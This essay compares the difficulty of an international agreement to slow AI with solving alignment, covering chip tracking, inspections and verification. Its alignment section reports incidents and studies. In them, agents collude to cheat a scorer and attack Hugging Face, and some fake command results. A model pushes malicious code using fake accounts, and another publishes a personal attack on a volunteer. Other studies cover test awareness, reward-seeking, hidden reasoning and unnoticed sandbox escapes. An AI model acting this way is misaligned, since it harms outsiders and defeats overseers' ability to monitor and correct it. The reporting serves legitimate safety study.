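Research is the hardest thing to check because so much of it needs very little compute. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale.

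Automating AI research would make a secret project harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. The project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, and software is easy to copy. But a large number of AI systems doing research would need chips to run on, so some of the work that used to happen in people's heads would become computing that could be detected. Governments could also monitor these systems far more intrusively than human researchers without raising the same legal and moral objections.

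Scher lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on research. They include AI systems that review a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, and full-time auditors like those the US has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978. These seem workable at known companies, but for everyone else a ban would depend mostly on deterrence. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, which would slow progress but not stop it.

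Training is harder to detect by searching for buildings when it is spread over many sites. Developers are getting better at combining distant groups of chips, so several clusters that each look harmless might together do a large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward, and they warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Limits on connections between pods of chips would help at sites that inspectors know about. Employees would also remain a source of evidence, because more sites usually mean more people.

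Inspectors would struggle to count the chips China already has when an agreement begins. American companies and TSMC have records of most of the chips they sold, but foreign records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories, and records of smuggled chips are unreliable or missing. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is uncertain by the equivalent of more than 100 clusters of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors could work backward from Chinese factories' production logs and purchases of memory and equipment, but only if Beijing opened its factories to them. Chips made after the agreement began would be much easier to follow, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment could probably prevent secret production of advanced chips for years.

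The trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest at military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, and the host country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested such an inspection. *Article X* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* would allow up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country. That would be enough to follow up the most serious leads, but far too few to search a country.

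Governments might accept a count of the chips at a military base more readily than an inspection of what those chips compute. The two countries could set a small allowance for military chips and keep all larger clusters at sites open to inspection. Military work would then remain secret, but neither army could train a frontier model at its own sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so rivals can sometimes agree to disclose locations. However, the United States and China probably won't agree to disclose what their military computers do, at least for now.

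### What inspectors could check, and when

Applied to the five levels of agreement, the evidence suggests roughly this:

| Level | Possible now | Possible after more development | Perhaps never possible with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and an incident channel | Whether the other side attends and answers | Little more needed | Whether it reports every incident |
| 2. Limits on use | Official policies and public statements | Little, because chip monitoring doesn't show who made a decision | Whether a human really made each major military decision |
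| 3. Shared tests and standards | Tests at the developer's site, with inspectors present | Whether the tested model is the one in use, without exposing its parameters | Whether a developer has an undisclosed small model |
| 4. Pacing | Construction of large data centers, and counts of declared chips | How developers divide compute between research and customers | Small experiments on algorithms |
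| 5. Ban on superintelligence | Whether large declared clusters have shut down | Whether chips that stay on do only permitted work | Whether anyone has a small cluster or works on forbidden ideas |

How much inspectors can check now depends heavily on access. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors on site could already count chips, sit in on tests or, easiest of all, confirm that a building has no power. Better technology would mainly make checks cheaper and less intrusive, and therefore easier for both governments to accept.

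Progress on that technology has been slow because very few people work on it. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for sealed-box designs, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware. A single large AI company spends far more in a year. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as short of both talent and funding, and says that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. American money can't easily fix the shortage in China, because Chinese engineers will have to take a device apart themselves before Beijing trusts it in its data centers.

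Scher and Thiergart estimate that sealed boxes would take two to three years to develop, produce and install, even with a serious effort. On that estimate, the boxes would not be ready within the six to twelve months that Amodei warned about in September 2026. A strict agreement signed in that period would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, informants and switched-off chips.

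## What it would take to solve alignment

The main reason to slow AI down by agreement is to give researchers time to solve alignment. How much time they need depends on what "solving" means, because people use the word for at least four different tasks:

- *Good behavior in ordinary use.* Today's models do what people ask, stay within the limits people set, and fail only rarely.
- *Trustworthy AI researchers.* AI systems become reliable enough that people can hand alignment research to them.
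- *Aligned superintelligence.* A system far more capable than people keeps doing what they intend, even when nobody could correct it.
- *Knowing that it worked.* Developers can tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned, before they depend on it.

Researchers would have to align superintelligence, and know that they had, to remove the need for an agreement against loss of control. If they succeeded without knowing it, cautious governments would still want to hold back. Good behavior in today's models is not enough, because their successors could fail in new ways. Trustworthy AI researchers might eventually solve alignment, but an agreement would still be useful while they worked. Even a complete solution would help only where developers used it, and it would not stop people from misusing AI.

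### How today's models behave

The leading models mostly do what people want on ordinary requests. Their most serious known failures in 2026 came during long, difficult tasks with little supervision, usually in tests.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were taking a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, found in about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and opened the message board on July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent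 days trying to learn how it worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get a better test score. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes they saw were trial runs and easy to notice. The attack is therefore poor evidence that current models seek power, but it strongly suggests that capable agents can cooperate to do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal.

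The inquiry was also narrow, since its terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar problem that month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in 9 of its 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports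 that nobody was harmed.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. When they separately asked it whether the attack would hurt anybody, it usually said yes after about four added facts. Yet even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

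Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and every clearly invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If they are right, the model already had enough moral knowledge to behave well, but its training to finish tasks interfered, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by teaching it more about right and wrong.

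They then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
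| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have attacked. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

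Failures have also happened outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used free software package, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to make him change his mind.

### Signs of progress

The rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5, which followed later in September, made no attempts.

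Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

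Researchers disagree about why the newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) contrasts two explanations, improved training and greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Some of it probably is, because developers knew exactly which behavior to train against, but its size is very uncertain.

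Better behavior doesn't always mean less danger, either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called the first Mythos model its best-aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared this to mountain guiding, where the most skilled guides take their clients to the most dangerous places.

### Telling whether a model is aligned

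Developers have three main ways to find out whether a model is aligned: testing how it behaves, reading the reasoning it writes down, and examining its internal workings. Two of these methods are getting worse. In September, *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argued that the world urgently needs better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

#### Tests of behavior

A test is much less informative when the model recognizes it. In one pre-release test, UK AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of episodes. A model could suspect a test and still behave the same way, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more worrying figure from Anthropic's own audits, which look at the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, treating the situation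 as a test affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is equally likely to be aligned or to behave well only when it detects that it is being graded. An aligned model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If the other kind usually fails to detect the test and passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50 to 83 percent. If it detects the test and passes 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51 percent. Running the test a thousand times would not help much if the model detected it every time.

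*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, shows how training could produce a model of this kind. The paper is about reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) seems to reward. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

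To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that taught abilities but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two. Then they gave both a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work:

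| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end, the model's honesty depended mainly on what it thought the grader wanted. The trend also appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority differed only in the code style they preferred. These were not the versions of o3 that the public used, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because pleasing the grader works in almost any training task. Standard safety training may not remove it, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants already gets full marks.

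#### Written reasoning

Most leading models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer or action. It has been one of the best sources of evidence about misbehavior. Almost everything known about why the agents attacked Hugging Face comes from reading their chains of thought.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI's report of December 2, found that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news summary by ifeng gives the main numbers:

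- **Hidden reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over what it writes.** Recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Escaping unnoticed.** Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its real attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models.

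The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. UK AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test measured how well the model could escape when told to, not how often it would try on its own. A developer that can't watch its models closely has to rely much more on their not wanting to escape.

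The decline seems to be a side effect of making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. It concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it measured this only indirectly. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had told reporters the same thing in September. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Mills that losing insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face."

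#### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. It is the most promising approach to reward-seeking, because two models that behave identically may work differently inside.

A single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model, can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore looked for features, which are combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model, including some connected with deception. Strengthening a feature changed what the model wrote.

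Features are better units of analysis than single neurons, but researchers still have to work out how an enormous number of features combine to produce a decision. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its parameters. So far, Anthropic's audits can connect a model's suspicion that it is being tested to a particular choice, but they can't establish how the same model would behave without that suspicion.

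### Why success today may not carry over

Even if the improvement since July were entirely real, it would not show that the same methods will work on superintelligence. When today's models misbehave, people can stop them and try again, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents in July. They might not get another chance with a system that could prevent them from correcting it.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much harm one failure does. In the simulated attacks, Mythos 5.1 overstepped in 0.3 percent of tempting situations, which is manageable if each failure loses a day's work. If any failure were an irrecoverable disaster, and each situation carried that 0.3 percent risk independently, the chance of disaster would reach 50 percent after about 230 situations.

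People also have to judge the behavior they reward. With some effort, they can recognize malicious code in a software project, but they might miss a flaw in a plan that no human could have devised. Training would then reward plans that look good to them, so a reward-seeking model would have no incentive to make sure its plans are actually good.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's current models, partly based on experience with earlier ones. It acknowledges that this argument is limited because abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos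 5.1. That rating covers existing models and provides very little information about superintelligence.

### How hard researchers think it is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, hold the most pessimistic prominent view of alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training selects for behavior that scores well, and a huge variety of inner goals could produce that behavior. They compare this to human evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness, and once they had the technology, they invented sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI's goals could similarly lead it away from the behavior it was trained for once it has options that it lacked during training.

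Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that researchers would get no second chance if their methods failed on an AI strong enough to take over. Researchers can practice only on systems too weak to do so, and then the methods have to work the first time on one that can. Space probes pose the same problem, because engineers can't repair them after launch, and experienced agencies have lost many to small mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to fail on the first try, so they want a treaty.

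Other researchers expect steady empirical progress. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, argued that language models understand a lot about what people want before anyone starts to align them, and that researchers can improve their methods by trial and error on real systems. He also argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, so people can supervise systems somewhat more capable than they are. On this view, each generation of models is similar enough to the last that failures appear in minor forms first. Amodei's belief that careful development can make the risks very small relies on a similar assumption.

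Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of alignment as unknown and considers cases ranging from fairly easy to practically impossible. The company says its job will be to raise the alarm if the evidence points toward the impossible case.

The main disagreement is over whether the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The empiricists can point out that the agents in July failed visibly, over something trivial, and that Anthropic's next models did much better within months. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can reply that researchers had predicted this kind of failure for years and companies still didn't prevent it, and that a model that learns to recognize tests will look just like one that has improved.

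The empiricists are probably right about the next few generations of models, because developers can still detect and study most serious failures. Their case gets weaker as models get better at hiding their reasoning, because developers can't learn from failures they don't notice. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved".

### Handing the work to AI

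Many researchers who doubt that people can align superintelligence on their own hope that AI will do it for them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The idea survived even though OpenAI broke up the team responsible less than a year later.

A big advantage of the plan is that developers would only have to align a system about as capable as a good human researcher, rather than align superintelligence directly. They could then run thousands of copies of that system to help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next. If AI research is speeding up because AI does more of it, alignment research will have to speed up too or fall further behind.

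AI isn't ready to take over the work. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. It also found that the model was substantially better than its predecessor on tasks whose results can be verified.

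That last qualification is central to the main objection, which is that people may be unable to check the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formalized proof is written so that a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Alignment has no such checker. If an AI system reports that a new training method makes its successors honest, people can confirm that the successors pass the available tests, but passing them isn't enough to show that the successors are honest.

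A reward-seeking AI doing alignment research would make this worse even without a hostile plan, because it would produce the results most likely to convince its supervisors, much as the agents in July tried to convince the scorer. An AI with goals of its own could leave a subtle flaw in the method meant to align its successor.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes experiments from conceptual arguments. Experiments are easier to check because other people can repeat them. Conceptual arguments, such as the claim that a method will keep working on systems nobody has built, are much harder to check, and human experts already disagree about them. So AI may soon help a lot with monitoring, interpretability and training current models, but less with determining whether any of that work carries over to superintelligence.

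Supervisors could give AI models doing research problems with known answers, reward them for finding flaws in one another's work, and use models from different developers so that they are less likely to miss the same flaws. These checks should catch a lot of careless work, but they are less convincing against models that cooperate, as the agents on the message board did without being asked. People can't read everything themselves, either. Mills reports that one researcher concluded from the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

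It is therefore safest to hand alignment research over to AIs while they are still close to human ability and still write down most of their reasoning. According to ifeng's summary, UK AISI has seen no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

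## Which of the two is harder

People who compare the two tasks often set the easy version of one against the hard version of the other. An incident channel is obviously easier to get than an aligned superintelligence, and a chatbot that follows instructions is easier to build than a worldwide ban is to negotiate. It is fairer to pair each level of agreement with the kind of alignment that would do a similar job:

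| Level of agreement | Closest kind of alignment | What both would achieve | Which looks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and an incident channel | Good behavior in ordinary use | Less harm from accidents | Alignment: governments can set up a phone line now, but models still cause incidents |
| 2. Limits on use | None | Nothing in common | No comparison: an aligned system would still obey an official who misused it |
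| 3. Shared tests and standards | Knowing that it worked, for current models | Warning before anyone relies on a dangerous model | The agreement: it needs working tests and a rival's consent |
| 4. Pacing | Trustworthy AI researchers | More alignment research before the next generation of models | Unclear: the rival's consent and a way to check the AI's work are both missing |
| 5. Ban on superintelligence | Aligned superintelligence, and knowing that it worked | No loss of control of superintelligence | Unclear: neither government wants the ban, and nobody knows how to do the alignment |

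Pacing and trustworthy AI researchers are the closest match, because both would allow more alignment work before the next generation of models. Suppose alignment researchers do 10 units of work a year and a new generation arrives every year. They could do 20 units before the next generation if pacing stretched the interval to two years, or if AI doubled their output. But pacing might collapse halfway through, and the AI's half of the work might be wrong in ways nobody noticed.

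A ban removes the danger only while it lasts, and MIRI's draft agreement would lift it once work could proceed without catastrophic risk. Unless countries were willing to keep the ban forever, somebody would still have to solve alignment, though the ban might give researchers decades to work on it.

### Six features that affect the difficulty

For the two most demanding levels of agreement, the comparison looks like this:

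| Feature | Pacing or a ban | Aligning superintelligence | Easier on this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent it needs | Both governments', and later that of other countries with large clusters | Nobody's for the research, but every developer's for using the result | Alignment |
| Whether people can see and correct failure | Failed talks are obvious and can resume, though cheating may stay hidden | Often in weak models, perhaps never in a superintelligence | Agreement |
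| Precedents | A mixed record of arms control | None for a system more capable than people | Agreement |
| Whether people can recognize success | Mostly, at sites they know about | Not with current tests | Agreement |
| How long it has to last | As long as the danger does | Just as long, but developers can reuse a method that works | Alignment |
| Whether money and AI labor speed it up | They speed up verification technology, but not consent | They speed up experiments a lot, and judgments about the results much less | Alignment |

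The rows split evenly. An agreement does better on questions about whether people know how to do the work, and alignment on questions about whether enough people are willing to do it.

Even a small annual risk of collapse can make an agreement unlikely to last for decades. At 5 percent a year, an agreement would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. An alignment method could also fail when a new kind of system appeared, but it wouldn't stop working because of a change of president.

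The lack of precedents matters most for superintelligence. Engineers have made other dangerous machines, such as passenger aircraft, very safe, but they learned much of what they know from crashes.

### The case that an agreement is easier

Grace complains that AI safety researchers treat enormous obstacles in alignment as a reason to make an enormous effort, but treat obstacles to slowing AI down as a reason to give up. Grace calls the second response a "can't do attitude" and thinks the field of technical safety would not exist if people had treated it the same way.

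Grace also argues that restraint is ordinary, since people have held back many technologies that seem to have substantial economic value over concerns about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. Nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although Grace thinks these would make them more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement between countries to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies there.

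In these examples, countries didn't have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma. Grace compares them to people everywhere not eating sand, which nobody has to enforce because almost nobody would gain by eating it. If superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, governments could decide not to build it for the same reason, and spreading good information would achieve much of what a treaty would.

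Slowing something down also requires less understanding than making it work. Regulators often slow an industry by accident, and Grace expects that even poorly aimed rules would slow AI on balance, because "destruction is easier than creation." A government could stop large training runs by cutting off the electricity, while an alignment researcher has to get many things right.

The weakest part of Grace's argument is the comparison with other technologies. Most of them offered no prospect of a decisive military advantage over another country. The exceptions on Grace's list are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which the great powers built before accepting some limits. A vaccine regulator also has authority over the companies it regulates. The list is therefore good evidence that governments can restrain AI companies at home, but weaker evidence that rival governments can restrain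 each other. Human cloning is the best counterexample, but no military expected it to help win a war soon.

In 2022 Grace guessed, while admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down." In September 2026, the heads of four leading labs publicly backed pacing, but by early December the concrete result was a delay of a few weeks at one company. It is still early, but conviction is evidently not enough, because each lab leader is also afraid of the others.

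Yudkowsky and Soares, the MIRI researchers, rely more on the consequences of failure. Negotiators who fail can try again next year, but developers may get only one attempt at aligning a system that is able to take over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of negotiation has a 10 percent chance of producing an agreement. Over five years, the chance of at least one success is 41 percent. That is about the same as a single attempt at alignment with a 40 percent chance of success, which is four times the chance of a treaty in any one year. The advantage disappears if the negotiators have only one year.

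This argument is most persuasive to people who already doubt that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Optimists expect developers to get many attempts before the one that has to succeed.

Yudkowsky has never thought restraint would be easy, either. In a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, he wrote, "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI' because GPUs", the chips that run AI, "are everywhere". He expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so restraint by the leaders alone would only delay the disaster. The essay makes one exception, for a world that completely halts progress in both AI hardware and software. MIRI's later draft treaty is meant to create almost exactly these conditions, which is why it requires small clusters to be registered and bans research as well as large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a treaty because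 they think the alternative is nearly hopeless.

*What if we just didn't build AGI*, a forum post written after a 12-week course on AI safety, calls not building AGI an "obvious (though not easy) solution." The post is right that a ban is easy to describe, though it is hard to get people to accept one. By contrast, nobody can yet write down the steps for aligning a superintelligence.

### The case that alignment is easier

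Grace was partly replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had raised three objections to slowing AI down. In Grace's summary, they are:

- **Losing a race.** Pressure from the AI safety community would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, so more reckless developers would get there first.
- **The difficulty of coordination.** Coordinating with the whole world "seems wildly tricky," partly because some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to."
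- **Losing friends.** Researchers who build AI are on good terms with those who work on safety, and a campaign against their work could end a friendship that makes labs take safety seriously.

Grace uses a simple game to answer the worry about losing a race. A player loses 1 unit by building AI. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that everybody loses 10. A player should always build when that chance is below 45 percent and never build when it is above 90 percent. In between, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player should build only if the other does. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that the AI contest is an arms race. That is true, but most people who run AI companies or governments would put the risk well below 45 percent, so in this game they would build.

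In a more complicated model by Grace, each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the rival. A player's best choice is to put everything into safety even when doing so makes it certain to lose the race, the rival puts everything into speed, and an unaligned system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The shared safety work makes the rival's system half as safe as it could possibly be, and that is worth more to the player than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

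Grace uses this result to argue against racing, but it also supports people who prefer alignment research. The player in the model helps make the rival's AI safer without negotiating. American researchers can do the same by publishing a method that Chinese developers then use. But the model assumes that half of the safety work carries over, which might be far too high if the rival is in a hurry and the method slows it down.

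Grace answers the objection about friends by saying that many AI researchers share the worry, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. The long list of lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that Grace was right. An older warning by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has held up better in Washington. Byrnes expected regulation to slow research to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought such regulation would turn AI researchers against the people who proposed it.

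A more basic argument is that preventing something valuable takes more cooperation than doing something, because nearly everyone able to do it has to hold back. A few hundred good researchers might solve alignment even if everyone else ignored the project, but a few hundred determined engineers with enough chips could defeat a ban. The reward for breaking the ban also grows as more people obey it.

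The premise that alignment needs nobody else's consent is the weakest one here, because it holds for discovering a method but not for using it. If one company aligns its superintelligence and another doesn't, the second system is as dangerous as before, unless the first is powerful enough to stop it. An AI that prevents everyone else from building AI is close to the godlike machine that Grace made fun of. Even if ten developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of applying the method properly, the chance that all ten would is only about 60 percent.

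Alignment still has an advantage over an arms-control agreement, because a developer usually wants its own system to obey it. A company gives up a lot by holding back, but an alignment method that takes little time or money mostly improves its product. The advantage shrinks as the method requires more of either. If alignment added six months to every release, a developer would have the same reason to skip it as to ignore a pause. Developers also tend to release a system once it is reliable enough for their own purposes, and the rest of the world may need it to be more reliable than that.

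Solving alignment would let an agreement require everyone who builds advanced AI to use the alignment method, instead of banning everyone from building it. This requirement is easier to enforce than a ban, but only if the method is inexpensive and inspectors can tell who has used it.

These arguments suggest that neither task is harder in every sense. Aligning a superintelligence, and knowing that it is aligned, looks harder to work out, while a ban looks harder to get people to accept. If the two governments were determined to stop large training runs, they could begin within weeks by sending inspectors and shutting off power. If they were determined to align superintelligence, they could spend a lot more money on it, but they wouldn't know what to spend it on.

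### Whether time makes an agreement easier

*Why AGI is not like climate change* observes that "most global coordination problems get easier with time," but treats AI as an exception. People on AI safety forums have argued about this for years, and their main reasons support opposite conclusions.

Several trends would make restraint harder:

- Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so more groups can afford to build a dangerous system.
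- Impressive demonstrations convince more governments and investors that the prize is worth having.
- People give up a distant benefit more easily than one that seems about to arrive.

Others would make it easier:

- More people accept that a misaligned system could be a catastrophe for everyone, including its builder.
- Monitoring technology improves, so each side can check on the other.
- Better computer security lets a company wait without worrying that a thief will take its work and release it first.
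- As safety research matures, people can name the particular problem that developers must solve before they continue, which is easier to agree on than a general call for caution.

Both sets of predictions have partly come true. In 2019, an informed observer could reasonably expect DeepMind to build AGI first if anyone built it soon. By the end of 2025, five American developers had enormous stocks of chips, and several Chinese companies were close behind. Over the same period, the fear of losing control of AI grew from a fringe concern into one that presidents discussed.

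As time passes, leaders therefore seem to become more willing to restrain AI but less able to enforce restraint. An agreement would be easiest when leaders are frightened and frontier development still depends on a few big clusters. That period may never come. Frontier chips are still concentrated today, but leaders aren't frightened enough, and they may become so only after a much smaller cluster can train a dangerous model.

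Alignment research has a similar tension. More capable models make experiments more informative, because researchers can study systems closer to the ones they worry about. Grace mentions this as a reason to save any slowdown for later. But newer models are also harder to monitor, so researchers lose part of what they gain by waiting.

### The deadline both tasks share

How fast AI advances determines how long negotiators and alignment researchers have. The most thorough outside study of that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staff. The study concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

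Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on an index that combines many test scores. METR's central figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

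*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions about the cause.

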